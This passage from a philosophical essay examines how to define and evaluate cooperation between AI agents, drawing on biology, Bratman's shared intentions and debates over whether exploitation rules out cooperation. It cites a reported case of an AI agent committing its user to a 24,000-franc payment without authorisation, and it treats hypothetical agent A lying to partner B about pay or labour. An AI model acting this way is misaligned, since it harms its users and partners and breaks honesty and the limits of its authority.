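We could also compare the outcome with what would have happened without the agent. Without A, B nets 10, so A helps B by 20 in EVEN and by 2 in LOPSIDED, and leaves B worse off by 5 in LOSS. LOPSIDED now counts as help, although A offered it purely out of self-interest.

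In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg tested whether people think about help in this way. They note that a child who tries to help with the grocery shopping may slow a parent down, so intending to help isn't the same as helping. In their experiments, participants watched a red agent try to reach a star in limited time while a blue agent, which could move boxes, tried to help or hinder it. In two of the scenes, participants thought blue was about equally likely to be helping and had made a similar effort, but red needed blue's help to reach the star in only one of them. Participants held blue more responsible for red's success in that scene. They gave blue little credit when red succeeded despite blue's attempts to hinder it.

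Across three experiments, the best predictor of these judgements combined blue's apparent intention with the difference its actions made, and neither was enough alone. Wu and colleagues asked about responsibility, which isn't quite the same as cooperation, but the result suggests that a score based only on payoffs will sometimes differ from ordinary judgements, for instance about A's mistyped offer.

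*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* defines *altruistic regret* as how far the partner's payoff falls below what it would get in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for it. In the joint job, A's altruistic regret is the score by B's payoff with the sign reversed, because a self-interested A picks the equilibrium that is worst for B. In other games, altruistic regret can also count some harm that a self-interested player would do anyway. The only equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, gives each player 1. A player who defects on a cooperator leaves the cooperator with 0, so the defector's altruistic regret is 1, but its score by the partner's payoff is 0 because a self-interested player would also defect.

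The paper's main result is a theorem about an AI agent that learns from records of how people in some community work together. The agent first imitates them until it can tell what its partner wants, then commits to a way of acting and lets the partner adapt. The theorem puts an upper limit on the agent's expected altruistic regret, provided that people in the community adapt well to whomever they work with and reach good equilibria with each other. With enough records, the limit becomes small. The number of records needed grows exponentially with the length of the imitation phase, but not with the length of the whole relationship. The paper describes the second phase as trying to "coerce" the partner, in quotation marks, into a strategy that benefits the partner. So an agent could achieve low altruistic regret while dictating how the two of them work.

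Researchers who study teams of people and AI systems have proposed measuring dependence instead of benefit. Their measure, *constructive interdependence*, is how much teammates rely on each other's actions to reach a shared goal. They use it because it is hard to tell from a team's reward how its members worked together. This measure would distinguish a real team from two agents who each do well separately, but not EVEN from LOPSIDED or LOSS, since A and B need each other equally in all three.

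### Cooperation in evolutionary biology

Biologists had similar trouble with the word. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner complained that progress suffers when researchers use one term for different things or different terms for the same thing. In *Microbial Primer* (2024), West and Griffin count a behaviour as cooperation if it benefits another individual and natural selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. Elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but elephants did not evolve to produce dung because it benefits beetles, so this is not cooperation. Similarly, a strain of bacteria whose waste feeds another strain is not cooperating unless it evolved to produce extra waste because feeding the other strain brought it more in return.

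Biologists disagree with Barnett and colleagues about that last case. Giving in order to get something back counts as cooperation in biology, but it doesn't count under a comparison with self-interest. Both approaches exclude by-products like dung, because a self-interested elephant would produce just as much of it. For AI agents, training could play the role of natural selection. A's offer would then count as cooperation in the biologists' sense if training taught A to leave B with 12 because B wouldn't work for less than it could earn alone. B's work would also count if B learned to do it because A pays for what it finds useful.

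The evolutionary definition doesn't require the benefit to be mutual. Many bacteria release molecules that collect iron, which neighbouring cells can then use. West and Griffin describe how to test whether this is cooperation. If it is, a strain that makes the molecules should grow better than one that doesn't when each grows separately, but worse when they grow together, because the non-producers share the iron without the burden of making the molecules. Biologists call the non-producers cheats, and the producers are still cooperating when cheats exploit them. In the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, cheats gradually replace the producers, until the bacteria switch to a way of getting iron that is less efficient but that others can't exploit.

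So one side can cooperate while the other doesn't. Bshary and Bergmüller's *Distinguishing four fundamental approaches to the evolution of helping* therefore uses separate terms for behaviours and interactions. In their terms, someone who invests in a partner and gets nothing back has behaved cooperatively, but the interaction was not cooperation. An interaction is "mutual cooperation" when both parties' immediate payoffs rise, and "exploitation" when one rises and the other falls. Compared with working alone, EVEN and LOPSIDED are mutual cooperation and LOSS is exploitation. This technical sense of "exploitation" doesn't cover exploitation that benefits both parties.

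Other research on the evolution of cooperation uses looser or stricter definitions. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* uses "cooperation" for any behaviour that benefits someone else. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* requires that the behaviour be costly and that its benefit to the other party exceed the cost. The table applies these definitions to each agent's part in the joint job, measuring costs and benefits relative to working alone.

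| What counts as cooperation | A in LOPSIDED | B in LOPSIDED | A in LOSS | B in LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting someone else | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Benefiting someone else, and selected at least partly for that | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Benefiting someone else at a smaller cost to oneself | No | No | No | Yes |
| Doing more for the partner than a self-interested agent would | No | No | No | Yes, if that agent knew the real terms |

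In LOSS, B loses 5 and A gains 45. A self-interested agent who knew the real terms would have refused, so B scores 45 for believing A. Under the two stricter standards, B therefore counts as cooperating when A tricks it into a bad deal, but not when it knowingly accepts a poor deal that is less bad.

All four rows concern what one agent does for another. *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species* also mentions a definition of cooperation as two or more individuals acting, together or in turn, to achieve a shared goal. Under this definition, if A and B shared the goal of finishing the job, they cooperated in LOSS too, regardless of who gained from it.

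## Cooperation as acting together for a common purpose

Definitions based on a shared goal depend more on how the parties organise their actions than on who benefits. One argument for these definitions is that people can benefit each other without acting together.

*On 'cooperation'* (Brennan and Sayre-McCord, 2018) distinguishes three meanings of the word. The first is *positive interdependence*, where each party's actions raise the other's payoff. In the second, the parties also coordinate to produce these benefits. In the third, the parties act as they do because both will benefit.

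Their example of bare positive interdependence is two neighbours on a country lane. Both are keen gardeners, partly for pleasure and partly because a spectacular garden raises the value of their own house. It also raises the value of the house next door. The neighbours never coordinate, and neither is trying to make the lane beautiful. They could be rivals who each wish the other's garden were worse. Each still benefits from the other's work, as long as the rivalry matters less to them than the rise in property values.

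Brennan and Sayre-McCord are reluctant to call this cooperation. Positive interdependence is a property of the outcome and can come about by accident. It also occurs in symbiosis, where two species benefit each other without any motive for doing so. Yet the neighbours would score highly on a measure based on payoffs.

Requiring coordination excludes the neighbours, but requiring a motive may not, because each might garden partly for the other's sake. Brennan and Sayre-McCord accept that this would be cooperation in the motivational sense, although neither neighbour would do anything differently. An evaluator who saw only the gardens couldn't detect this kind of cooperation. All three senses require both parties to benefit, but none specifies how they should divide the benefits or the work.

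### Shared intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the best-known account of how acting together differs from acting individually. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) describes two friends walking down Fifth Avenue with a stranger alongside. All three keep a similar pace and avoid bumping into each other. Their behaviour may be in equilibrium, and they may all know this, but only the friends are walking together. This is a problem for defining cooperation as playing an equilibrium, even one that is good for everybody.

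Bratman answers that the friends share an intention. In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1999, first published in 1992), he notes that two people can paint a house together without cooperating, for instance if neither knows about the other. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) explains that cooperative painters respond to each other and are committed to both the joint activity and supporting each other.

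Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, spells out what sharing an intention involves, using two people who travel to Boston:

1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. Throwing the other person into the car trunk doesn't qualify.
3. Each intends that they respond to each other and that their detailed plans *mesh*, meaning that both plans can succeed together.
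4. Each will keep the intention if the other does, and only then, other things being equal.
5. Each is in a position to know all this about the other.

If one painter plans to paint the whole house green and the other plans to paint it purple, their plans don't mesh. Bratman argues that these conditions are sufficient for acting together when the agents carry out their plans rationally. He leaves open whether they are necessary, so an evaluator can't conclude that two agents acted separately just because one condition fails.

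On this account, the travellers have a reason to help each other even if they don't care about each other's welfare. If one can't manage the luggage and the other intends that they both get to Boston, the other would defeat that intention by refusing to help.

Bratman calls activity of this kind *shared intentional activity*, and treats *shared cooperative activity* as a narrower class. In the 1992 paper, shared cooperative activity requires participants to be committed to helping each other in at least some circumstances. Bratman later used the term in a moralised sense that excludes coercion, as Blomberg (2021) explains in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill, in his lecture *Joint Action*, reads Bratman as excluding deception too, and quotes Bratman's admission that drawing the line here takes "a bit of linguistic legislation".

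None of Bratman's conditions concerns how the partners divide benefits or burdens, and the partners may have different reasons for taking part. A shared intention serves partly as a framework for bargaining, so they can already be acting together while they argue about who gets what. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that acting together always creates obligations to play one's part. Bratman disagrees, and gives the counterexample of two admirers of Ayn Rand who sing a duet after each has announced that neither owes the other anything. He accepts that partners often have moral obligations to each other, but thinks these need a separate justification.

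### Joint action and a cooperative attitude

Tuomela (1993) includes conditions on division in *What Is Cooperation?*. He defines cooperation as a kind of joint action, and joint action in the full sense requires an explicit or implicit agreement to act together. Passers-by who spontaneously push a bus that is sliding down a hill don't meet this requirement, and players who both choose "cooperate" in a prisoner's dilemma often don't either.

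Tuomela then separates the type of action from the attitude people bring to it. An action is of a cooperative type if helping the others do their parts well also serves one's own interests in the activity, as when people carry a table upstairs together. Chess is not of this type, because a player who helps the opponent play well is more likely to lose. Buying and selling is not either, because the parties' interests are partly opposed. But people can perform any of these actions with a cooperative attitude, which means willingly doing their part, taking on a reasonable share of any extra work the task requires, and being ready to do more when the gains outweigh the drawbacks. Someone with a non-cooperative attitude contributes as little as possible. A joint action is fully cooperative when it is of a cooperative type and the participants have a cooperative attitude.

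His conditions on benefits are that participants can expect to do no worse than they would alone, and that those who contribute more get more. He allows that many real activities don't meet the first condition, for instance when people take part because someone hired or coerced them. The condition on burdens is part of the cooperative attitude, since each participant must accept a reasonable share of the extra work.

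### The joint job

EVEN can count as cooperation under all of these accounts. The verdicts on the other two deals vary.

| Account | Condition on benefits | Condition on burdens | LOPSIDED | LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated positive interdependence | Both gain | None | Counts | Does not count |
| Bratman's shared intentional activity | None | Plans must mesh | Can count | Depends on the lie |
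| Bratman's shared cooperative activity | None | Plans must mesh, with some commitment to help | Can count | Does not count if deception is excluded |
| Tuomela's fully cooperative joint action | Nobody expects to lose, and larger contributors get more | Each accepts a reasonable share of extra work | Depends on what A contributes | Depends on the lie |

In LOPSIDED, A and B both plan for A to do 10 units of the labour and B to do 30. These plans mesh as well as those in EVEN. If A planned to do 10 and B planned to do 20, their plans would not mesh, because a quarter of the labour would remain undone. Bratman's account therefore requires the agents to have compatible plans about who does what, but it does not restrict how they divide the labour.

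LOPSIDED is harder to fit into Tuomela's account. If labour is the only contribution, B contributes more than A but gets less. If A also found the job or supplied valuable tools, A may have contributed more overall. An evaluator who applies this condition has to decide how much each contribution is worth, which is already part of the dispute about fairness.

Whether A and B share an intention in LOSS depends on what A lied about. Suppose A promises B half the proceeds, they each do half the labour, and A then hands over only 25. A nets 55 and B nets 5. Their plans for the work meshed, and each may have helped the other throughout, so if the activity is only the work, it can be shared intentional activity. If the activity includes dividing the money, their plans did not mesh, because A's plan to keep 75 and B's plan to receive 50 could not both succeed.

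Suppose A lies about the labour. B agrees to do 20 units for a payment of 40, but A does only 5 and leaves B to do 35. The payoffs are again 55 and 5, but their plans for the work itself conflict. If A lies about the purpose, so that B thinks they are repairing a machine that A means to strip for parts, they do not even intend the same activity.

Tuomela's account also distinguishes these lies. An agent that does 5 units after promising 20 is contributing as little as it can, so it lacks a cooperative attitude. An agent that cheats only on the pay may have done its share of the work willingly. Tuomela's formal definition requires that people work willingly and that they can do this type of job together without anyone losing. People can meet it even if someone actually loses, so this version of LOSS could qualify as fully cooperative.

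### What an evaluator could observe

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses John Searle's example of people scattered around a park who run to a shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers performing in the same park could make exactly the same movements. Only the dancers are acting together, but a recording of the movements wouldn't show the difference. An evaluator would need to know what each group planned, or what its members would have done if something had gone wrong.

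AI agents' plans may be available in writing. *COOP²* (2026) proposes a way to define and observe cooperation among language-model agents by tracking their plans, messages and the state of the task. Agents carry out their plans until one of the plans finishes, fails or becomes impossible, or until a message arrives. The affected agents then think again. Records like these let an evaluator check whether an agent revised its plan because of what its partner did.

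A stated goal is weaker evidence, because writing a goal down doesn't ensure that people and agents interpret it compatibly (*Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams*, 2026). In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. They had the same stated goal, but his plan didn't include a large payment. Yao proposes that courts use interaction logs to find the point where an agent departed from what its user had authorised. An evaluator could use the same logs to check whether plans meshed.

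The easiest way to test for help is to make something go wrong. Suppose B's tools break halfway through the joint job. If A intends for them to finish together, it should change its plan, lend tools or take over some of the work. If A merely expected B to deliver, it might wait or look for another worker. The test is most informative when A gets paid either way, because A then has no separate financial reason to help.

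Asking the people involved is less reliable. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops a scale for how cooperative a partner seems, on the grounds that people judge a partner by its behaviour during the activity. But Yao notes that when an agent only appears to share users' plan, they often treat it as a competent partner and oversee it less.

Some systems leave no plans to inspect. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) describes agents that work on a shared artifact and respond to its current state, without communicating about intentions or modelling each other's. An evaluator might see only the agents' roles, their instructions and the result. The agents may still be cooperating, since Salomone-Sehr argues that employees can cooperate just by filling their roles, without sharing an intention.

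Butterfill's lecture offers a concept that fits these cases. Actions have a *collective goal* if they are directed to an outcome and this isn't just because each action is directed to it separately. Actions meet this condition if they are coordinated in a way that would normally make the outcome more likely. When two people lift a block by pulling on opposite ends of a rope, their actions can have a collective goal whatever they have in mind, because the rope coordinates their pulling. An evaluator can check for a collective goal without attributing any mental states, but Butterfill says that a collective goal implies nothing about cooperation.

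### Evidence from animals that hunt together

Biologists also have to infer joint action from behaviour. In *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025) try to connect "thin" evolutionary accounts of cooperation, which apply even to microbes, with "thick" philosophical accounts, which require sophisticated minds.

The thin accounts have trouble separating joint action from mere strategic behaviour. In the game of Hawk-Dove, two animals compete for food, and in one kind of equilibrium an aggressive animal takes everything while the other backs down to avoid a fight. Downes and colleagues, following the economists Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden, point out that many philosophical accounts would seem to imply that the pair has a joint intention, which is strange when one of them gets nothing.

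They suggest placing group behaviour on a spectrum from aggregative, where individuals pursue their own ends side by side, to interactive. Signs of interaction include keeping track of partners' numbers and positions, adapting to changes as a group, and communicating. They apply this to wolves in Yellowstone National Park. A lone wolf can sometimes kill an elk, and success increases with group size up to four wolves. In larger groups, individuals contribute less and free-ride. Bison are more dangerous, and success in hunting them increases with group size up to eleven wolves. Groups of four or fewer are about half as likely to pursue bison as elk, which suggests that wolves take account of how many partners they have.

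Spinner dolphins off Hawaii provide stronger evidence. Groups of 16 to 28 herd fish into a dense patch, form a circle around it and take turns darting in to feed in pairs. Researchers found no evidence of cheating, but they inferred the dolphins' positions from sonar. It is also unclear whether the dolphins signal to each other or just use each other's clicks as cues.

An evaluator could run similar comparisons with AI agents by varying the number of partners and how much the job depends on them. If A's effort falls as soon as a spare worker is available, A resembles a wolf in a large elk hunt. But these signs are about how closely agents work together, and A and B could show all of them in LOPSIDED.

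### Whether AI systems have the required intentions

Yao objects that current AI systems do not form shared intentions, have no normative commitments and cannot take part in genuine common knowledge. On this view, an agent that adjusts to feedback and breaks a user's goal into steps creates a "functional illusion" of shared cooperative activity. Yao supports this only by citing a 2004 paper, written long before agents that plan and use tools. Yao's legal proposal doesn't depend on the claim, because it uses Bratman's conditions only to diagnose where an interaction went wrong.

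Bratman's conditions may also demand more than cooperation requires. Blomberg notes that they require intentions about other people's intentions, which young children seem to lack even though they appear to act together cooperatively. If children can cooperate without meeting the conditions, an AI system's failure to meet them doesn't show that it can't cooperate. *Evolutionarily Primitive Social Entities* (2026) applies Bratman's theory to chimpanzees that hunt in groups in Ivory Coast, and argues that Bratman hasn't ruled out intentions that don't involve concepts.

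The functional reply to Yao's objection draws on Bratman, who understands an intention by its role in planning and the norms that go with that role. An agent with an intention looks for means to carry it out, rules out incompatible options and tends not to reconsider. A shared intention coordinates the partners' actions and plans and structures their bargaining. Bratman leaves open that different underlying structures could play this role. He was writing about people, but if the role is what matters, an AI system whose internal states play it would have the relevant kind of intention.

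This reply requires more than a well-written plan, because an agent may write a plan that has no influence on what it does. Suppose A agrees to the joint job and someone then offers A slightly better-paid work scheduled for the same time. If A's plan functions as an intention, A should normally turn the offer down or first work out with B how to do both. If A takes the offer without telling B, the plan was not functioning as an intention. Passing this test would support the claim that A intends to finish the job with B, but A could pass it as easily on the terms of LOPSIDED as on those of EVEN.

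## Does exploitation rule out cooperation?

An agent can share an intention with a partner and still exploit that partner. Salomone-Sehr argued in the journal *Ethics* in 2022 that cooperation takes more than a shared intention, and that exploitation rules out cooperation. Olle Blomberg and Erik Malmqvist replied in the same journal in 2024 that cooperation and exploitation are compatible.

### Two conditions

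Salomone-Sehr wants to describe the everyday notion of cooperation. On his account, people cooperate if and only if their activities meet two conditions. The *coordination condition* requires that the activities interlock to serve a common purpose. The *agency condition* requires that no participant undermines, or tries to undermine, another's agency as part of the activity.

The coordination condition requires both a common purpose and interlocking activities. Two boxers in a clinch adjust to each other's moves, but they have no common purpose because each is trying to frustrate the other. Two people who pick up bottles on the same beach may have the same purpose, but their activities don't interlock if they take no notice of each other.

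The condition is otherwise easy to meet, because the participants don't have to care about the purpose. Workers on an assembly line serve their supervisor's project even if they only want to get through the shift. Salomone-Sehr also counts a climber who half-heartedly follows a friend's unwanted instructions, and tired commuters who avoid bumping into each other in a crowded station. So the agency condition has to exclude most of the cases that don't seem cooperative.

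He thinks coercion undermines agency by bypassing it and exploitation does so by hijacking it. He draws on the philosopher Edward Craig, who distinguished treating people as informants, with whom we share a purpose, from treating them as mere sources of information. Similarly, people who cooperate don't treat each other as mere sources of effort.

### The footballers

The main case is about two footballers, Azealia and Bryn, who play for the same team. They can score by sharing the effort and praise equally, or by one letting the other do much more of the work and get most of the praise. Each would most like to be the one who shines, but if both try to outshine each other, they fail to score, which is the worst result for both.

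Azealia holds back, and Bryn takes advantage of this to outshine her. Azealia knows that she is competitive and might spoil the move if she forgot what was going on, so she keeps it firmly in mind that Bryn will outshine her. Both therefore intend to score by way of Bryn outshining Azealia. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Azealia and Bryn act on an intention they share.
2. They don't cooperate, because Bryn takes advantage of Azealia's cooperativeness.
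3. So people can act on a shared intention without cooperating.
4. What prevents cooperation in such cases is that one participant undermines another's agency.
5. Exploitation undermines agency.
6. So exploitation rules out cooperation.

The case only weakly supports the second step. Bryn gets more of the praise, but she also does more of the work, whereas in LOPSIDED A gets more and does less. Tuomela thought larger contributors should get more, and by that standard Bryn's share may be fair. She does exploit Azealia in the technical sense, because outshining a teammate who holds back is a best reply, but showing that this is unfair takes a further argument. The case would be stronger if Azealia did most of the running while Bryn tapped the ball in and took the credit.

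Azealia and Bryn share an intention to score together, so their activity looks cooperative when described that way. Salomone-Sehr replies that the issue is then little more than terminological. He also changes the case so that Bryn threatens Azealia before the match until she agrees to be outshone. He says that scoring the goal is then not cooperative under any description, in one ordinary use of "cooperative", but adds in a note that he doesn't need to decide whether we should adopt that use.

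His conclusion can be read in two ways. If whether people cooperate depends on how their activity is described, A and B may cooperate in finishing the job but not in finishing it through A taking advantage of B. If it doesn't depend on the description, they don't cooperate at all. Exploitation rules out cooperation entirely only on the second reading.

### Coerced joint activity

Salomone-Sehr takes another case from Bratman, in which Japanese troops force British prisoners to build a bridge over the River Kwai during the Second World War. The troops and the prisoners might share an intention to build it, but Salomone-Sehr denies that they cooperate, because the troops coerce the prisoners. He reports that the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, by contrast, thinks people minimally cooperate whenever they carry out an intention they share, even if one of them coerced the other. Ludwig reserves a richer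 notion of cooperation for people who are also willing to help each other.

Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, holds that the troops and the prisoners do act together. On his account, people act together if and only if their activities conform to a common plan and the plan helps explain why they all conform to it. The prisoners would have acted differently without the threats, but they still use their own agency to carry out the plan. He contrasts them with Bratman's captive in the car trunk, whose agency plays no part in the trip.

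This makes it harder to say what "bypassing" agency means. If coercion bypassed the prisoners' agency as completely as the trunk bypasses the captive's, they wouldn't be acting at all. "Bypassing" must therefore mean something weaker, perhaps that they act only because of a threat. Exploitation may involve no threat, so we then need to know what interferes with agency in that case.

Salomone-Sehr also allows that coercion may sometimes leave agency intact. Suppose two thieves have agreed to steal diamonds, and one gets distracted by some gold chains. If the other coerces him into sticking to the plan, this may help him do what he had set out to do. Salomone-Sehr concludes that coercion might usually, but not always, prevent cooperation, and suggests that the same may be true of exploitation. In his view, undermining agency, or trying to, prevents cooperation. This weakens the fifth step of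 the argument above, because exploitation that left agency intact would be compatible with cooperation.

### The break with mutual benefit

In the paper's main text, though, he explicitly departs from the game-theoretic notion of cooperation as mutual benefit. He thinks this notion contains a grain of truth, because activities without coercion or exploitation usually benefit everyone involved. But his example of exploited workers shows that people can benefit from an activity he doesn't count as cooperative.

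The two conceptions also differ on activities that go wrong. Suppose A and B agree to the terms of EVEN, but a flood ruins part of what they make and each nets only 5. Both would have done better alone, so on a strict reading of mutual benefit they didn't cooperate. On Salomone-Sehr's account they did cooperate, since they worked for a common purpose and neither undermined the other's agency.

His account also makes cooperation depend on circumstances that have little to do with the work. He notes that an owner may have to pay starvation wages to stay in business, and so violate the agency condition more or less unintentionally. Two factories could have the same machines, the same shifts and equally friendly managers, but if one pays fairly and the other exploits its workers because of fierce competition, then on his account only the workers in the first cooperate with their employer.

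### The reply by Blomberg and Malmqvist

In *Cooperative activity, shared intention, and exploitation*, Blomberg and Malmqvist (2024) object that Salomone-Sehr's account captures a different notion of cooperation from the sociopsychological one that theories of shared agency have focused on. They also object that his interpretation of the agency condition is too demanding because it makes cooperation incompatible with exploitation, which they find implausible.

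If they are right about the two notions, the footballer example doesn't refute the theories of shared agency. A theory of how people's attitudes fit together when they act jointly can be true even if some joint action is unfair, just as a theory of conversation can be true even if some conversations are manipulative. In *Intentional cooperation*, Blomberg had earlier proposed a psychological account on which people cooperate when they act as if to bring about the goal of a properly functioning single body of which they would be parts. This condition concerns how people approach a task, so someone could meet it while doing badly paid work.

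Salomone-Sehr could accept that there are two notions of cooperation, since he set out to describe the everyday one. But his account would then add to theories of shared agency rather than correct them.

The objection that his account is too demanding would still matter, because it concerns whether he has described cooperation correctly. The objection is to how he interprets the agency condition, so one could keep the condition but interpret "undermining" more narrowly, for example as covering threats and lies but not low pay.

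### A consenting worker

An example from Malmqvist and Szigeti's *Exploitation and Joint Action* (2019) tests whether exploitation rules out cooperation. A woman emigrates to escape poverty and badly needs an income. An elderly man offers her domestic work and tells her openly that it will be hard and the pay very modest. She knows he can dismiss her whenever he likes, but she accepts because she has no better option. He neither threatens nor deceives her, and she is better off with the job, but he could have offered more and didn't because he had no need to. Malmqvist and Szigeti think there is a good case that he exploits her.

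Suppose a man and his housekeeper plan the week's meals together, he tells her when guests are coming, and she rearranges her work when he is ill. Next door, another housekeeper does the same things for her employer for twice the pay. If the man exploits his housekeeper, Salomone-Sehr has to say that only the pair next door cooperate, although an observer could watch both households for a month and see no difference in how they work together.

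This seems to support Blomberg and Malmqvist, but it isn't decisive, because two interactions can look the same and still differ in kind. Someone may hand over money as a gift or because they are being blackmailed, and we wouldn't call the blackmailed person generous. The question is whether "cooperate" is more like "give generously", which depends on why someone acts, or more like "hand over", which doesn't.

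### Whether exploitation undermines agency

The woman understands the offer and chooses her best option, so if the man hijacks her agency, he does so without interfering with her choice. Whether that is possible depends on which account of exploitation we accept.

It fits Vrousalis's account best, because he thinks exploiters dominate the people they exploit. The woman works hard partly because the man could dismiss her at any time, so in a sense she acts on his reasons rather than her own. But EVEN can also be exploitation on Vrousalis's account, so an evaluator who combined that account with the agency condition might have to deny that A and B cooperated in EVEN.

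If exploitation is defined by unfair shares, its connection with agency is much weaker. Paying someone too little is unfair, but it doesn't by itself stop them from understanding their situation or acting on their own judgement. Ferguson also thinks that people can validly consent to unfair terms. If B's consent is valid, it is hard to see how A has hijacked B's agency. If A obtained that consent by fraud or coercion, A did undermine B's agency, but we can say so without mentioning exploitation. The agency condition would then exclude lies and threats, but not unfair division by itself.

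A deal could also wrong B without affecting B's agency. *How Exploitation Harms*, a University of Gothenburg research project running from 2024 to 2026, seeks to show that exploitation damages the exploited party's standing as an equal, even when they consent and gain in other ways. The woman may decide freely and still have lower standing than the man in their dealings. A definition of cooperation that excludes such cases would need a condition on equal standing as well as the condition on agency.

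So the fifth step is true on some accounts of exploitation and doubtful on others. Salomone-Sehr's argument about coercion is more secure, because a threat directly interferes with someone's choice.

There may be a further problem if A and B are AI systems. Zuolo argues in *Cooperation with Animals?* that people interact with computers but don't cooperate with them, because a computer can't refuse a correctly given order and has no good of its own, so nobody can harm it. The point about refusal doesn't apply to an agent that can turn down A's terms. The point about harm depends on whether AI systems can have interests, which is a much harder question. If B has no interests, A can't exploit B in the moral sense, but A may still exploit the person B works for.

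### Who cooperated?

In the second step of the argument, Salomone-Sehr contrasts cooperation with taking advantage of someone's cooperativeness. But Bryn can take advantage of Azealia's cooperativeness only if Azealia is cooperative, so the contrast is a reason to say that Azealia cooperated and Bryn didn't. Similarly, when only one player defects in the prisoner's dilemma, the other player's move is still labelled cooperation.

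Salomone-Sehr can accept this, because his conditions determine whether a group cooperates, and a cooperative person can belong to a group that doesn't meet them. He also says that people who coerce or exploit others behave uncooperatively, although they act together with their victims. On his view, A and B act together in LOPSIDED, and B may behave cooperatively, but A doesn't, so the pair doesn't cooperate.

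In ordinary speech, cooperation can also be one-sided. We say that a suspect cooperates with the police, but not usually that the police cooperate with the suspect. Cooperation can even happen under threat, as when a gunman tells bank staff to cooperate. To show that his commuters cooperate, Salomone-Sehr points out that transport staff might thank them for their cooperation. By the same reasoning, bank staff who hand over the money cooperate with the gunman, which conflicts with the agency condition. He could plausibly reply that "cooperate" only means "comply" here, but commuters who stand on the right of the escalator may only be complying too.

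Whether a group cooperates also depends on who belongs to it. The agency condition applies to every participant, so a single foreman who exploits a single trainee prevents a firm of a thousand people from cooperating as a whole, though the other employees can still cooperate among themselves. *Massively Shared Agency* (Shapiro, 2011) opens with a remark by Karl Marx that the cooperation of wage labourers is entirely brought about by the capital that employs them. Marx thought employers exploited these labourers, but still called their joint work cooperation. His usage is consistent with Salomone-Sehr's account if the group includes only the workers, who don't exploit each other, but not if it also includes the owner.

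People can cooperate in exploiting someone else as well. Malmqvist and Szigeti add a son to the story of the migrant worker and compare three versions:

- In one, the son lives elsewhere and gets some of the money his father saves, without knowing where it came from.
- In another, he presses his father for money and tells him to cut his household costs, without caring how.
- In the last, he lives at home, suggests hiring the woman, interprets for his father and enjoys the meals she cooks.

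They argue that the son who lives at home exploits the woman together with his father, because the two share an intention to use her labour on terms that suit them and adjust to each other as they do so. The son who presses for money is to blame for contributing to the exploitation, but he doesn't act jointly with his father, since it would suit him just as well if his father spent less on food.

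On Salomone-Sehr's account, the father and son can cooperate with each other at home while neither cooperates with the woman who does the housework. This is coherent, but it means that although she does most of the work, she may be the only person in the house who isn't cooperating with anyone.

### The complaint about unfair shares

The political philosopher John Rawls wrote about how to distribute the benefits and burdens of social cooperation. The phrase suggests an argument against Salomone-Sehr. If B complains that A took an unfair share of the benefits of their cooperation, the complaint seems to presuppose that they cooperated. If exploitation ruled out cooperation, B's complaint would be false whenever A had exploited B.

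A joint commitment can support the same argument. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality* attributes to Gilbert the idea that people who commit themselves to acting together are entitled to rebuke each other for not sharing the spoils fairly. On this view, an unfair division violates a commitment the partners made, so it doesn't show that they never acted together, though this leaves open whether they cooperated.

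The easiest reply is to reword the complaint so that it doesn't mention cooperation. B can say that A took an unfair share of what they produced together. Salomone-Sehr can give this reply because he thinks exploited people do act together with their exploiters.

But the rewording has a cost for anyone who thinks that duties of fairness depend on cooperation. These three claims can't all be true:

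- A owes B a fair share only if they cooperate.
- A and B don't cooperate if A exploits B.
- A violates a duty to give B a fair share by exploiting B.

If the first two claims were true, A could escape the duty by exploiting B. Salomone-Sehr can avoid this result by rejecting the first claim and holding that acting together, or just making a deal, is enough to create the duty. Faraci's reply to the nonworseness claim supports the same response. Anyone who wants to keep the first claim has a good reason to reject the second.

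Zuolo discusses a version of this problem in debates about animals. Some philosophers argue that people owe justice to animals because animals contribute to human society. Mark Coeckelbergh counts even exploitative relations with farm animals as cooperation, and so thinks they fall within the scope of justice. In animal experiments, humans get most of the benefits and the animals make nearly all the sacrifices, which Philip Kitcher takes as a reason to change the balance.

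Zuolo asks how Coeckelbergh can object to exploitative cooperation if "cooperation" is a non-normative term. This is a fair question for Coeckelbergh, who uses cooperation to establish that we have obligations to animals. It is less of a problem for people in general. We can call an exchange a trade and still criticise it as unfair, because our standard of fairness doesn't have to come from the definition of "trade".

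Zuolo argues that cooperation has an internal norm, which some cases meet fully and others imperfectly. Exploitative cooperation can therefore count as a defective kind of cooperation. He compares this to the Aristotelian idea of a citizen, which describes members of a political community but also sets a standard for how they should behave. Some interactions are too defective to count as cooperation at all. Zuolo wouldn't say that enslaved people on American tobacco plantations cooperated with their owners, who forced them to work and deeply harmed them.

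This is a reasonable compromise, but it requires judging how much unfairness is too much. Zuolo's main test is whether an arrangement is structurally detrimental to one party's welfare. LOPSIDED could be a defective case of cooperation because B gains 2, while an arrangement that regularly left B with 5 would not be cooperation at all.

### LOPSIDED and LOSS

The table compares the main views, assuming that A exploits B in both cases. If A doesn't exploit B in LOPSIDED, perhaps because A took on most of the risk, Salomone-Sehr can count it as cooperation too.

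| What the view requires | LOPSIDED | LOSS |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties gain | Cooperation | Not cooperation |
| Coordination, and nobody undermines another's agency | Not cooperation, if exploitation undermines agency | Not cooperation |
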